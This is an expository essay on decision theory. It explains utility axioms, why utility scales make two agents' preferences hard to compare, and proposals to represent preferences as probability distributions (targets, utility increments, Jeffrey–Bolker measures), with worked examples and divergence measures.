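# Representing preferences as probability distributions over outcomes, and comparing agents by them

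## Preferences, utility and the difficulty of comparing two agents

Decision theorists usually represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a person. Utility functions work well for describing one agent but badly for comparing two, because the theorist can choose any zero point and unit size, and chooses them separately for each agent.

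Several authors have proposed replacing the utility function with a probability distribution that gives most of the probability to the outcomes an agent wants most. Probabilities must add up to one, which seems to remove the need to choose a zero or a unit, and statisticians have long had ways to measure how much two distributions differ. But it is not obvious that this makes two agents' goals comparable, and the first difficulty is in the definition of a utility function.

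### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is one of the mutually exclusive ways things may turn out. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, treated as an option the agent can prefer or reject. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. A mixture of lotteries is also a lottery. If L offers three prizes with probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and M offers them with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), then playing L with probability 0.6 and M otherwise gives the prizes probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

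L ≿ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M. If M ≿ L also holds, the agent is indifferent between them (L ~ M). Otherwise, the agent strictly prefers L (L ≻ M). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory with a 1944 book on games, gave four axioms that such a relation must satisfy before numbers can represent it.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L. A commuter choosing between a bus and a taxi satisfies this by preferring one or by finding them equally good. The axiom rules out having no view. This is a mild requirement for buses and taxis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the harder case of whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Someone might reasonably have no ranking here, and an agent with gaps like that needs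 to be treated differently.

Transitivity requires that if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk. The usual defence is that people who break this rule can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose she prefers milk to tea instead. Starting with milk, she swaps it for coffee, swaps the coffee for tea, and then pays a little to swap the tea for milk, which leaves her with the drink she started with and less money.

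Under the continuity axiom, if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good as M. So no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every chance of it, however small. For example, people will accept the tiny chance of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 note they have dropped, though few would say they would risk their lives for $10.

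Under the independence axiom, L ≿ M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportion. This holds for any N, as long as L and M get some of the probability. Suppose a friend will cook tonight if a coin lands heads, and you will eat leftovers if it lands tails. If you prefer her curry to her risotto, you should ask for the curry, whatever the leftovers are. This is the axiom that people most famously break, often without seeming irrational.

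### How a lottery fixes a utility number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ L(x)·u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L, and the sum runs over all outcomes. EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the theorem again in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

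The proof is constructive, so it also gives a way to measure utility. We first assign 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to the worst. In the Stanford entry's example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If it were 1/20, Bangkok would be hardly better for her than Amsterdam, since a 1/20 chance of Cardiff would make up the difference. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) and other work on eliciting preferences call a lottery between the best and worst outcomes a "standard gamble".

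Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes, so there is a best and a worst. Continuity implies that each outcome in between is exactly as good as a gamble between the best and the worst at some probability. Independence makes that probability unique, because a gamble with a higher chance of the best outcome must be strictly better than one with a lower chance.

Independence also extends the result from single outcomes to lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and its standard gamble, so she should not mind if the gamble replaces Bangkok in the lottery. She then has a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and 3/8 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same substitution turns any lottery into a gamble between the best and the worst outcome, in which the chance of the best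 equals the lottery's expected utility. She can therefore compare two lotteries by checking which gives the greater chance of Cardiff after this substitution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read the theorem. A theorist may take utilities as basic and use them to tell the agent what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them. Preferences leave two features of u open, so someone who takes preferences as basic has no reason to believe in either feature.

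### Why the scale is arbitrary

Nothing forced the choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. Suppose another function v also represents the traveller's preferences. Because she is indifferent between any outcome x and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability u(x), v must satisfy

v(x) = u(x)·v(Cardiff) + (1 − u(x))·v(Amsterdam),

which rearranges to v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a = v(Cardiff) − v(Amsterdam) and b = v(Amsterdam). The number a is positive because she prefers Cardiff. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok has to get 4, and v = 4u + 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is an affine transformation. Any such transformation changes all expected utilities in the same way and so leaves every ranking of lotteries as it was. The derivation shows that there are no others: the preferences fix u up to an affine transformation and no further.

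The textbook chapter *Preference* points out that temperature scales have the same freedom. 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice as hot. The ratio between two differences stays the same when the scale changes, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on every scale.

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) showed that this ratio has a meaning in terms of choices. The first step is larger than the second exactly when the traveller would rather go to Bangkok for certain than toss a coin between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Here she would, because Bangkok has utility 0.75 and the coin toss 0.5. So we can tell from a person's own choices which of two improvements matters more to her.

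### Two agents, two scales

Her choices cannot show how much an improvement matters to her compared with how much it matters to somebody else. Suppose a second traveller ranks the cities the same way and has the same balancing chance of 3/4. The two agree about every lottery over these cities, so the same utility function represents them both. But one may want very much to go to Cardiff, while the other dislikes all the cities and just dislikes Cardiff least.

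In symbols, "agent 1 wants x rather than y more than agent 2 does" would have to mean that

u₁(x) − u₁(y) > u₂(x) − u₂(y).

Suppose both agents prefer x to y, and we say that agent 1's preference is stronger because u₁(x) − u₁(y) is greater than u₂(x) − u₂(y). Multiplying u₂ by a large enough number makes this claim false, and multiplying it by a small enough positive number makes it true. Agent 2 chooses exactly as before in either case. The claim therefore has no meaning yet, in the sense that the two agents' preferences cannot settle whether it is true.

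Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds of utility comparison that everyday talk confuses, neither of which the axioms provide. Deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket means comparing differences in utility, which requires a common unit but no common zero. Deciding which of two people is worse off means comparing levels of utility. Utilitarianism depends on comparing differences because it adds up everybody's utility, while John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, in the version that uses utilities, depends on comparing levels.

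The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory doesn't rule out comparing two people's utilities. Richard Jeffrey's *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) calls the impression that it does widespread and unfounded, because the theory is about one person's preferences and doesn't depend on whether two people's utilities are comparable. Harsanyi goes further and argues that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing them. In his account, people's utilities differ because their upbringing, genes and experience differ, and the psychological laws that connect these factors to utility are the same for everyone. Someone deciding which friend should get a concert ticket, for example, is estimating what those laws imply for each friend. Harsanyi accepts that the estimate may be wrong but denies that this makes it meaningless.

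This is a fair defence of the ticket-giver, but it depends on knowing a good deal about the people concerned and on their sharing a psychology. If we know only what two agents prefer, we have nothing to estimate from and can only adopt a common scale by convention. There are many such conventions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two for the same weights on the features of an outcome, scaling them to sum to one in some places and to have a Euclidean length of one in others. The choice is harmless there because both versions describe a single set of preferences, but it can determine the result of a comparison between two agents.

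### What a distribution over outcomes can stand for

A preference distribution is a probability distribution over outcomes that represents what an agent wants. It is mathematically the same kind of object as a lottery, so the two are easy to confuse.

The distribution that gives Cardiff 0.6, Bangkok 0.35 and Amsterdam 0.05 can be read as a lottery or as a preference distribution. As a lottery, it is a ticket that someone might offer the first traveller. Its expected utility for her is 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.75, or about 0.86, so she would choose it over a guaranteed trip to Bangkok but not over a guaranteed trip to Cardiff. As a preference distribution, it describes how much each city appeals to her (Cardiff most, Bangkok rather less and Amsterdam hardly at all), and no destination is drawn from it.

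Her utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0 are also not a preference distribution, because they sum to 1.75 rather than 1. Each is a separate probability, the chance of Cardiff in some standard gamble. Turning preferences into a distribution requires a further rule, and there are several candidates.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats a goal as a probability distribution over desirable observations. A preference for cats, for example, becomes a high probability of seeing what one sees when petting a cat. In this model the distribution is also the agent's prediction, so the agent expects what it wants. Usually, expectations and wants differ. A traveller who wants to go to Cardiff may be quite sure that she will end up in Amsterdam, and her preference distribution should record only what she wants.

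Uncertainty about somebody's preferences is different again. A friend booking the trip without asking the traveller may think it 70% likely that her favourite is Cardiff and 30% likely that it is Amsterdam. Each percentage is the probability that a particular utility function describes her correctly, so the percentages measure the friend's ignorance. The friend could phone her and find out without changing what she wants. Researchers who study preference elicitation maintain this distinction. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) assumes a true utility function that stays fixed while the decision-maker's answers narrow down a set of candidates, and *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) likewise assumes that it is the modeller who has incomplete information.

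### Measuring one distribution against another

Four quantities are often used to compare distributions, and an example with two outcomes shows how they work. Let P assign probability 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails, and let Q assign 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails. All logarithms are natural.

We can measure the surprise of an outcome as minus the logarithm of its probability. Under P, heads has a surprise of 0.105 and tails has a surprise of 2.303. The entropy of P is the average surprise when outcomes are drawn from P, which is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, and with two outcomes it is highest for a fair coin, at 0.693.

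Cross-entropy is the average surprise of an observer who believes one distribution when the outcomes come from another. If the outcomes come from P = (0.9, 0.1) and the observer believes Q = (0.6, 0.4), the cross-entropy is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.551. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of P. It measures the extra average surprise from believing the wrong distribution, and is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome.

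| | Outcomes come from P | Outcomes come from Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Cross-entropy with the other distribution | 0.551 | 0.984 |
| KL divergence | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| Total variation distance | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two KL divergences differ because different mistakes add the most to each. Someone who believes P when Q is true sees tails four times in ten, with a surprise of 2.303 each time. If P and Q represented two agents' goals, the KL divergence between them would depend on which agent came first. Total variation distance is the same in either order.

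The measures can also differ greatly when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. Let R give heads a probability of 1. Its total variation distance from P is only 0.1, but the KL divergence is infinite when the outcomes come from P, because tails will eventually come up and R gives it no chance. When the outcomes come from R instead, the divergence is 0.105.

### Three agents and three outcomes

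The following example has three outcomes, A, B and C, and three agents that satisfy all four axioms. Each agent's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Agent 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | B, A, C |

The middle numbers come from standard gambles, as before. Agent 1 is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. Agent 2 is indifferent between C and an even chance of A or B. Agent 3 likes B best but A nearly as much. It is indifferent between A and a lottery with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C.

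Agent 2 has the same favourite outcome as agent 1, but agent 3 shares agent 1's dislike of C, so it is unclear which of them has goals closer to agent 1's.

*Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) divides measures of the distance between people's preferences into those that explicitly use utility functions and those that do not. A simple measure of the second kind is the number of pairs of outcomes that two agents rank in opposite orders. By this measure, agents 2 and 3 are equally far from agent 1, because agent 2 disagrees with agent 1 only about the order of B and C, and agent 3 only about the order of A and B.

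Adding up the absolute differences between two agents' utilities gives a total that depends on the scale chosen for each agent. If every scale runs from 0 to 1, the total is 1 between agents 1 and 2 and 0.6 between agents 1 and 3, so agent 3 appears closer to agent 1. But (9, 10, 0) describes agent 3's preferences just as well as (0.9, 1, 0), and using it raises the total between agents 1 and 3 to 17.5, which makes agent 2 appear closer.

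The agents' choices do not settle the comparison either. When all three outcomes are available, agent 2 picks A, which is ideal for agent 1. Without A, it picks C, the worst outcome for agent 1. Agent 3 picks B whenever B is available, even if A is too, and picks C only when there is no alternative. Agent 1 would therefore want agent 2 to choose on its behalf when all three outcomes are available, and agent 3 when A is not. The agents' preferences also differ in strength. Agent 3 only slightly prefers B to A, and would switch to A if choosing B carried more than a 10% risk of getting C instead. Agent 2 prefers C to B more strongly, and would give up C for a gamble between A and B only if the chance of A were better than even.

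## Utility as the chance of beating a random target

The traveller's utilities for the three cities were probabilities from separate gambles and did not form a single distribution. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) accounts for all of them with one random variable, a target. An agent prefers whichever lottery is more likely to do at least as well as the target. If the target is independent of the lotteries, this agent makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility.

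### From a utility function to a target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi start with lotteries over amounts of money between a lower and an upper limit. The agent satisfies the four axioms and prefers more money to less. Her utility function is then bounded, and we can rescale it to run from 0 at the lowest amount to 1 at the highest, which is one of several ways to fix the scale.

A cumulative distribution function gives, for each amount x, the probability that a random amount is no larger than x. It never falls as x grows, and it ends at 1. The rescaled utility function has the same properties, so it is the cumulative distribution function of some random amount T, with u(x) = P(T ≤ x). Castagnoli and Li Calzi call T a benchmark, and later authors mostly call it a target.

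Let X be the amount that a lottery L pays, and let T be independent of X, so that learning one would tell us nothing about the other. Then

EU(L) = Σ L(x)·u(x) = Σ L(x)·P(T ≤ x) = P(T ≤ X).

Each term in the sum is the probability of a possible payment multiplied by the probability that the payment is enough. We can multiply the two because the lottery and the target are independent. If the lottery has a continuous range of payments, an integral replaces the sum.

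The outcomes need not be money, as long as the agent can rank them. "T ≤ x" then means that x is at least as good as the target. For agent 1, the utilities of C, B and A are 0, 0.5 and 1. The probability that the target is a given outcome is the rise in utility from the next worse outcome, so agent 1's target is B with probability 0.5, A with probability 0.5, and never C. A lottery that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 for agent 1. If the target is A, the lottery meets it with probability 0.2. If the target is B, either A or B is good enough, so the probability is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The two targets are equally likely, so the lottery's overall chance of meeting the target is the average of 0.2 and 0.5, which is also 0.35.

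Earlier work had come close to this. Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, credit Karl Borch's 1968 paper on insurance with the same equation, which makes choosing the prospect with the highest probability of survival equivalent to maximising an expected utility. Berhold's *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions* (1973) used the resemblance between the two kinds of function to calculate a lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery.

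One of Berhold's cases combines a utility function shaped like a normal distribution function with a normally distributed payoff, and it is easy to solve using a random target. Suppose the target has mean 50 and standard deviation 30, and an investment's payoff has mean 80 and standard deviation 40. The payoff minus the target is then normal with mean 30 and standard deviation 50, so the payoff beats the target with probability 0.73. A sure payment of 68 has the same chance of beating the target, so 68 is the investment's certainty equivalent.

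### What the target might be

Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the target could represent, and admit that none seems completely convincing. It could be what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, as a gambler might leave the casino and play the stock market. It could be a minimum that she needs but doesn't know exactly. Or it could be what someone in her position can fairly expect. For example, a poor person can play bingo but may not be able to afford a casino's entrance fee.

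They think the target can explain attitudes to risk that a utility function only describes. An agent is risk-averse if she would rather have a lottery's average payment for certain than play the lottery. Her utility function is concave, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Read as the target's distribution function, this curve puts most of the probability on low amounts. A modest sure sum will therefore probably beat the target, and she gains little by gambling for more. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe her as believing in Murphy's Law.

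The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses. These people's utility function is S-shaped and steepest at their current wealth. A target that is most likely to be close to current wealth produces this shape. People also tend to mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that this is because nobody can expect to lose much more than they own, so the lower part of the target's distribution is confined to a short range. They add that most experiments used students, who own little, so the effect may partly be an artefact of the sample.

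This works if about half of the target's probability lies below current wealth, but it doesn't work for every lopsided target. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) gives the example of a lognormal target that peaks at current wealth and has a long upper tail. At any distance from that peak, the density is higher above it than below it, so a gain adds more utility than an equal loss takes away, whereas people give more weight to the loss.

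The target also gives a meaning to differences in utility. If y is better than x, then u(y) − u(x) is the probability that y meets the target and x does not. Castagnoli and Li Calzi argue that only one scale is possible once 0 stands for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one. However, that scale still depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose a fourth outcome D becomes possible, and agent 1 finds A exactly as good as an even chance of D or C. Its utilities for D, A, B and C are now 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The difference in utility between A and B has halved, although the agent ranks all lotteries over A, B and C as before.

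Castagnoli and Li Calzi move between ranges of outcomes by conditioning the target's distribution on the range. The new target is D with probability 0.5, and A or B with probability 0.25 each. If we condition on the target not being D, A and B have probability 0.5 each, as they did at first. This keeps one agent's utilities consistent across ranges, but it gives no reason to think the whole distance from worst to best matters equally to two agents.

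### Targets when nobody supplies the probabilities

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory takes the probabilities in a lottery as given, but in most decisions the agent has to judge them herself. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by starting with preferences over acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. For example, taking an umbrella leads to staying dry if it rains and to carrying it needlessly if it doesn't. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences over acts satisfy his axioms behaves as if she maximised expected utility, with a unique probability for each event and a utility function fixed up to an affine transformation.

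Bordley and LiCalzi show that the same axioms support the target reading. They rescale Savage's utility function to run from 0 to 1 and construct a random target whose distribution function is the rescaled utility. The target is defined on its own probability space, so it is independent of every act. Ranking acts by their probability of meeting the target then gives the agent's own ranking. They point out that nobody can tell from the choices of an agent who obeys Savage's axioms whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting a target.

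They see practical advantages in the language of targets. People find targets easier to understand than utilities, and an analyst can ask someone to draw a probability density for their target. The language of targets also distinguishes two situations that look the same in a utility function. The members of a university department may all want it to rank in the national top five but disagree about how many publications this takes, or each member may want to promote their own reputation. Differences between the members' distributions reflect different opinions about one goal in the first case and different goals in the second. Anyone who measures the distance between two target distributions therefore needs to know which situation applies, and can't learn this from the distributions themselves.

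Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility-Probability Duality*, accept the mathematics but not the interpretation. They call a utility of 0.75 a "preference probability", which comes from a standard gamble and isn't a belief that anything will happen. They want to keep beliefs about events separate from preferences over results. Bordley and LiCalzi would reply that "x meets the target" is an event someone could in principle observe. That is reasonable for a woman saving for retirement who doesn't know what it will cost. It is less reasonable for someone who simply likes Cardiff better than Bangkok, since the target in the proof is a mathematical construction and need not correspond to anything in her life.

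### When the target depends on what is on offer

If the target and the lottery are not independent, the agent can still maximise her chance of meeting the target, but this may no longer be equivalent to maximising expected utility. The probability that a payment x meets the target then depends on the circumstances in which she receives x.

Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of choosing between investments when inflation may be high or low. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and an investor needs a return of 9% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low. One portfolio returns 10% under high inflation and 5% under low inflation, and a second returns 5% under high inflation and 10% under low inflation. Each gives an even chance of 5% or 10%, so any utility function on returns ranks them equally. But the first always meets the target, while the second meets it only when inflation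 is low.

In this example, we can fix the problem simply by describing returns after inflation. The investor needs about 2% after inflation whether inflation is 7% or 1%, so the target no longer depends on the state and expected utility applies again. The problem arose because the original description of the outcomes left out something the investor cares about.

Sometimes the agent cannot list everything that affects her target. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, describe Julia, who is choosing investments for her retirement. The returns depend on the economy, but the amount she will need also depends on her health and family. Castagnoli and LiCalzi ask what her preferences over investments must be like if she ranks them by the probability of raising enough, when the amount she needs may be correlated with the returns.

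The main condition is Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom. If two acts lead to the same results whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on what those shared results are. With a finite number of states, at least three of which matter to the agent, and with preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and increasing in money, Castagnoli and LiCalzi proved that this principle holds exactly when the agent ranks each act f by

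V(f) = Σ Uᵢ(f(sᵢ)) = P(f ≥ T),

where f(sᵢ) is what the act pays in state sᵢ. The functions Uᵢ may differ from state to state, and Uᵢ(x) is the probability that state sᵢ occurs and x is enough in it. Economists call this state-dependent expected utility. To get back to a single utility function, Uᵢ(x) = P(sᵢ)·u(x), the agent must also satisfy a stronger condition called tradeoff consistency. Roughly, if replacing y with x is as great an improvement as replacing z with w in one event, the same must be true in any other event that matters. The target is then independent of the acts.

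The 2006 theorem also gives a unique probability for each state. Castagnoli and LiCalzi say that this fits the usual reading of such probabilities as the agent's beliefs, but the probabilities also depend on how much the payments matter to the agent in each state. The target must lie between the lowest and highest possible payments in every state, so a state's probability equals the difference between the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ in that state. Suppose an agent thinks high and low inflation equally likely, but the difference between the lowest and highest payments matters twice as much to her when inflation is high. The theorem then gives high inflation a probability of 2/3.

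Dependence between a lottery and the target can even make the agent choose a lottery that every expected-utility maximiser who likes money would reject. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) gives an example with five independent random numbers, say between 0 and 1. The target is the smaller of the first two. One lottery pays the larger of the first two, and another pays the largest of the other three. The largest of three numbers is more likely than the largest of two to exceed any given level, so the second lottery has the higher expected utility for any increasing utility function. But the larger of the first two numbers always beats the smaller, while the largest of the other three falls below both of them one time in ten. The agent who maximises her chance of meeting the target therefore takes the first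 lottery. So to evaluate a lottery, we need to know how its payments vary with the target as well as how probable they are.

Some kinds of dependence do not have such effects. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent who raises her expectations when she sees a promising lottery and lowers them when she sees a poor one. If her new target is a weighted average of her old target and what the lottery pays, the payment meets the new target exactly when it meets the old one, so her choices do not change.

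If the target's distribution depends on the lottery's distribution, expected utility usually fails, because changing the lottery's probabilities also changes the utilities. Castagnoli and Li Calzi used this to reinterpret a theory by the economist Mark Machina that does not assume the independence axiom. In their reinterpretation, one of Machina's more technical hypotheses becomes the assumption that the agent's target moves down as the lottery gets better, which they compare to hoping for the best and preparing for the worst.

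### Utility as a series of steps

In *An Information Theory For Preferences* (2003), Ali Abbas also rescales utility to run from 0 to 1. He then ranks the outcomes from worst to best and takes the difference between each utility and the one before it. These differences are never negative and add up to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution. He calls the list of them a utility-increment vector. When outcomes vary continuously, as with money, the corresponding object is the derivative of the rescaled utility function, which he calls a utility density.

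For a single agent, these steps are the probabilities of the target's possible values. Abbas uses the steps without a target, mainly to fill gaps in what an analyst knows about a person's preferences. If we know only how a person ranks five outcomes, any four non-negative steps that add up to one are compatible with the ranking. Abbas treats all such sequences of steps as equally likely and averages them, which gives four steps of 0.25 and utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. He calls this the principle of insufficient preference, after Laplace's rule of giving events equal probabilities when we have no reason to do otherwise.

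Equal steps also have the highest entropy, which suggests a rule for when we know more. We choose the steps with the highest entropy among those that fit everything the person has told us. If she says the middle outcome of the five has utility 0.8, the two lower steps must add up to 0.8 and the two upper steps to 0.2. The rule makes them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the five utilities are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. For money, if we know only a few utilities, the rule gives a curve made of straight lines between the known points. Abbas (2006) found in *Maximum Entropy Utility* that the rule yields the most commonly used types of utility function, depending on what the analyst knows.

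These utilities depend on how the analyst describes the outcomes, although Abbas calls them unbiased. If we know only that the traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the rule gives Bangkok a utility of 1/2. If we add Brussels to the list and she ranks it between Bangkok and Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility rises to 2/3, even though we have learned nothing about how she would choose between Bangkok and a gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam.

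The same problem affects money. For amounts from $1 to $100, the density with the highest entropy is uniform, and it gives $10 a utility of about 0.09. Abbas also calls a density proportional to 1/x uninformative, because statisticians use it that way for probabilities. That density gives a logarithmic utility function, in which $10 has a utility of 0.5. He defends the maximum-entropy rule with axioms that John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed for probabilities. One of these axioms requires the answer to be the same whatever coordinates we use. The rule can satisfy it only if the analyst also states a starting density and converts it along with the coordinates. A more general version of Abbas's method allows for this by picking the utility density with the smallest KL divergence from one the analyst supplies.

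### Entropy and risk

The entropy of a utility density is related to the agent's attitude to risk. Abbas works this out for exponential utility functions, whose density on amounts between a and b is

u′(x) = γe^(−γx) / (e^(−γa) − e^(−γb)).

The number γ measures risk aversion. When γ is close to 0, the density is almost uniform, the utility function is almost a straight line, and the agent values lotteries at about their average payment. The entropy is then near its maximum, ln(b − a). As γ grows, the density concentrates at the lowest amount, the utility function approaches a single step there, and the entropy falls without limit. Abbas interprets entropy as measuring how widely the density spreads around an aspiration level. An agent with low entropy divides outcomes sharply into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, while one with high entropy cares about every improvement.

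*Utility function estimation* (2007) builds on this result and notes that entropy has a single maximum, where the agent is neutral about risk. But entropy does not show whether an agent avoids risk or seeks it. As γ becomes more negative, the density concentrates at the highest amount and the entropy also falls without limit. On a range from 0 to 1, an agent with γ = 5, who would pay to avoid risks, and an agent with γ = −5, who would pay to take them, both have an entropy of about −0.65.

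We can distinguish these two agents by comparing their utility densities directly. Abbas proposes KL divergence for this. Abbas and Matheson propose another comparison, which they call utility dominance, where one rescaled utility function dominates another if it is never higher and is lower somewhere. For exponential utility functions on the same range, the less risk-averse agent's function dominates.

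In Abbas and Matheson's example, a firm wants to advertise a high target for an investment fund that will pay between nothing and $10 million, and it has three fund managers to choose from. For each manager, they find the fixed amount that the fund has a probability of reaching equal to the manager's expected utility from the fund. They call this amount the aspiration equivalent. It is $2 million for the least risk-averse manager, $1.4 million for the next and $1.1 million for the most risk-averse. The comparison makes sense because the managers all prefer more money to less and the range is the same for each of them, so their utility functions differ only in their attitudes to risk, which their choices can reveal.

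### Comparing the three agents

Abbas requires that the decision-maker can rank all the outcomes. The three agents in the running example can do this, so he can give each of them a vector of steps.

| | From worst to middle | From middle to best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.5 (C to B) | 0.5 (B to A) |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 (B to C) | 0.5 (C to A) |
| Agent 3 | 0.9 (C to A) | 0.1 (A to B) |

Agents 1 and 2 have the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), so the KL divergence between them is zero, as is any other distance. Yet agent 1 prefers B to C, and agent 2 prefers C to B. The vector shows how much utility rises from each rank to the next, but not which outcome holds each rank.

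Agent 3 does differ from agent 1, with a KL divergence of 0.51 when agent 1's steps come first and 0.37 when agent 3's do. But the difference isn't due to agent 3 preferring B to A, because an agent with agent 1's ranking and utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C would have the same vector as agent 3 and be just as far from agent 1. That agent would differ from agent 1 only in the gambles it accepts. For example, agent 1 would trade B for a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, and the other agent would not. So for agents with the same ranking, comparing steps means comparing attitudes to risk, as it did for the fund managers.

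An obvious remedy is to attach the steps to outcomes instead of ranks, which means going back to the distribution of each agent's target.

| Probability that the target is | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 now differ, with a total variation distance of 0.5. Agent 3 is a little closer to agent 1, at a distance of 0.4. KL divergence is less useful here because each agent's distribution gives its worst outcome a probability of zero, which makes the divergence between agents 1 and 2 infinite in both directions.

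The distributions are also misleading about what the agents want. Agent 3's favourite outcome is B, but its target is B only one time in ten. This is because an outcome's probability in this table depends on how much better it is than the next worse one, and agent 3 finds B hardly better than A. Suppose agent 3 instead valued A only as much as an even chance of B or C. Its target would then be A or B with probability 0.5 each, the same as agent 1's. Every measure of distance between the two distributions would be zero, even though the agents would still rank A and B in opposite orders.

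## Preference as a ratio of two probability measures

Weighting each outcome by its own utility is a more direct rule than using targets. It fits into a theory of preference that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. The mathematician Ethan Bolker soon supplied axioms for the theory. In it, an agent has a probability measure P and another measure Q, which weights events by both how likely they are and how much she wants them. Her preferences depend only on the ratio of Q to P.

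### Ranking events instead of lotteries

An event is a set of ways the world might be, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. Jeffrey's agent ranks events by how much she would like them to be true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a refreshing swim with friends. If the swim has a utility of 10 without cramp and 0 with it, and the agent thinks that swimming carries a 10% risk of cramp, then the swim is worth 9 to her.

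In general, let A₁, A₂ and so on be mutually exclusive ways in which the event A can come true. The desirability of A is

U(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A)·U(Aᵢ),

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the probability of Aᵢ given A. A swim with cramp also divides into cases in which the swimmer drowns and cases in which she doesn't. Bolker's axioms assume that every event divides further in this way, so the theory has no ultimate outcomes whose utility is independent of the agent's beliefs.

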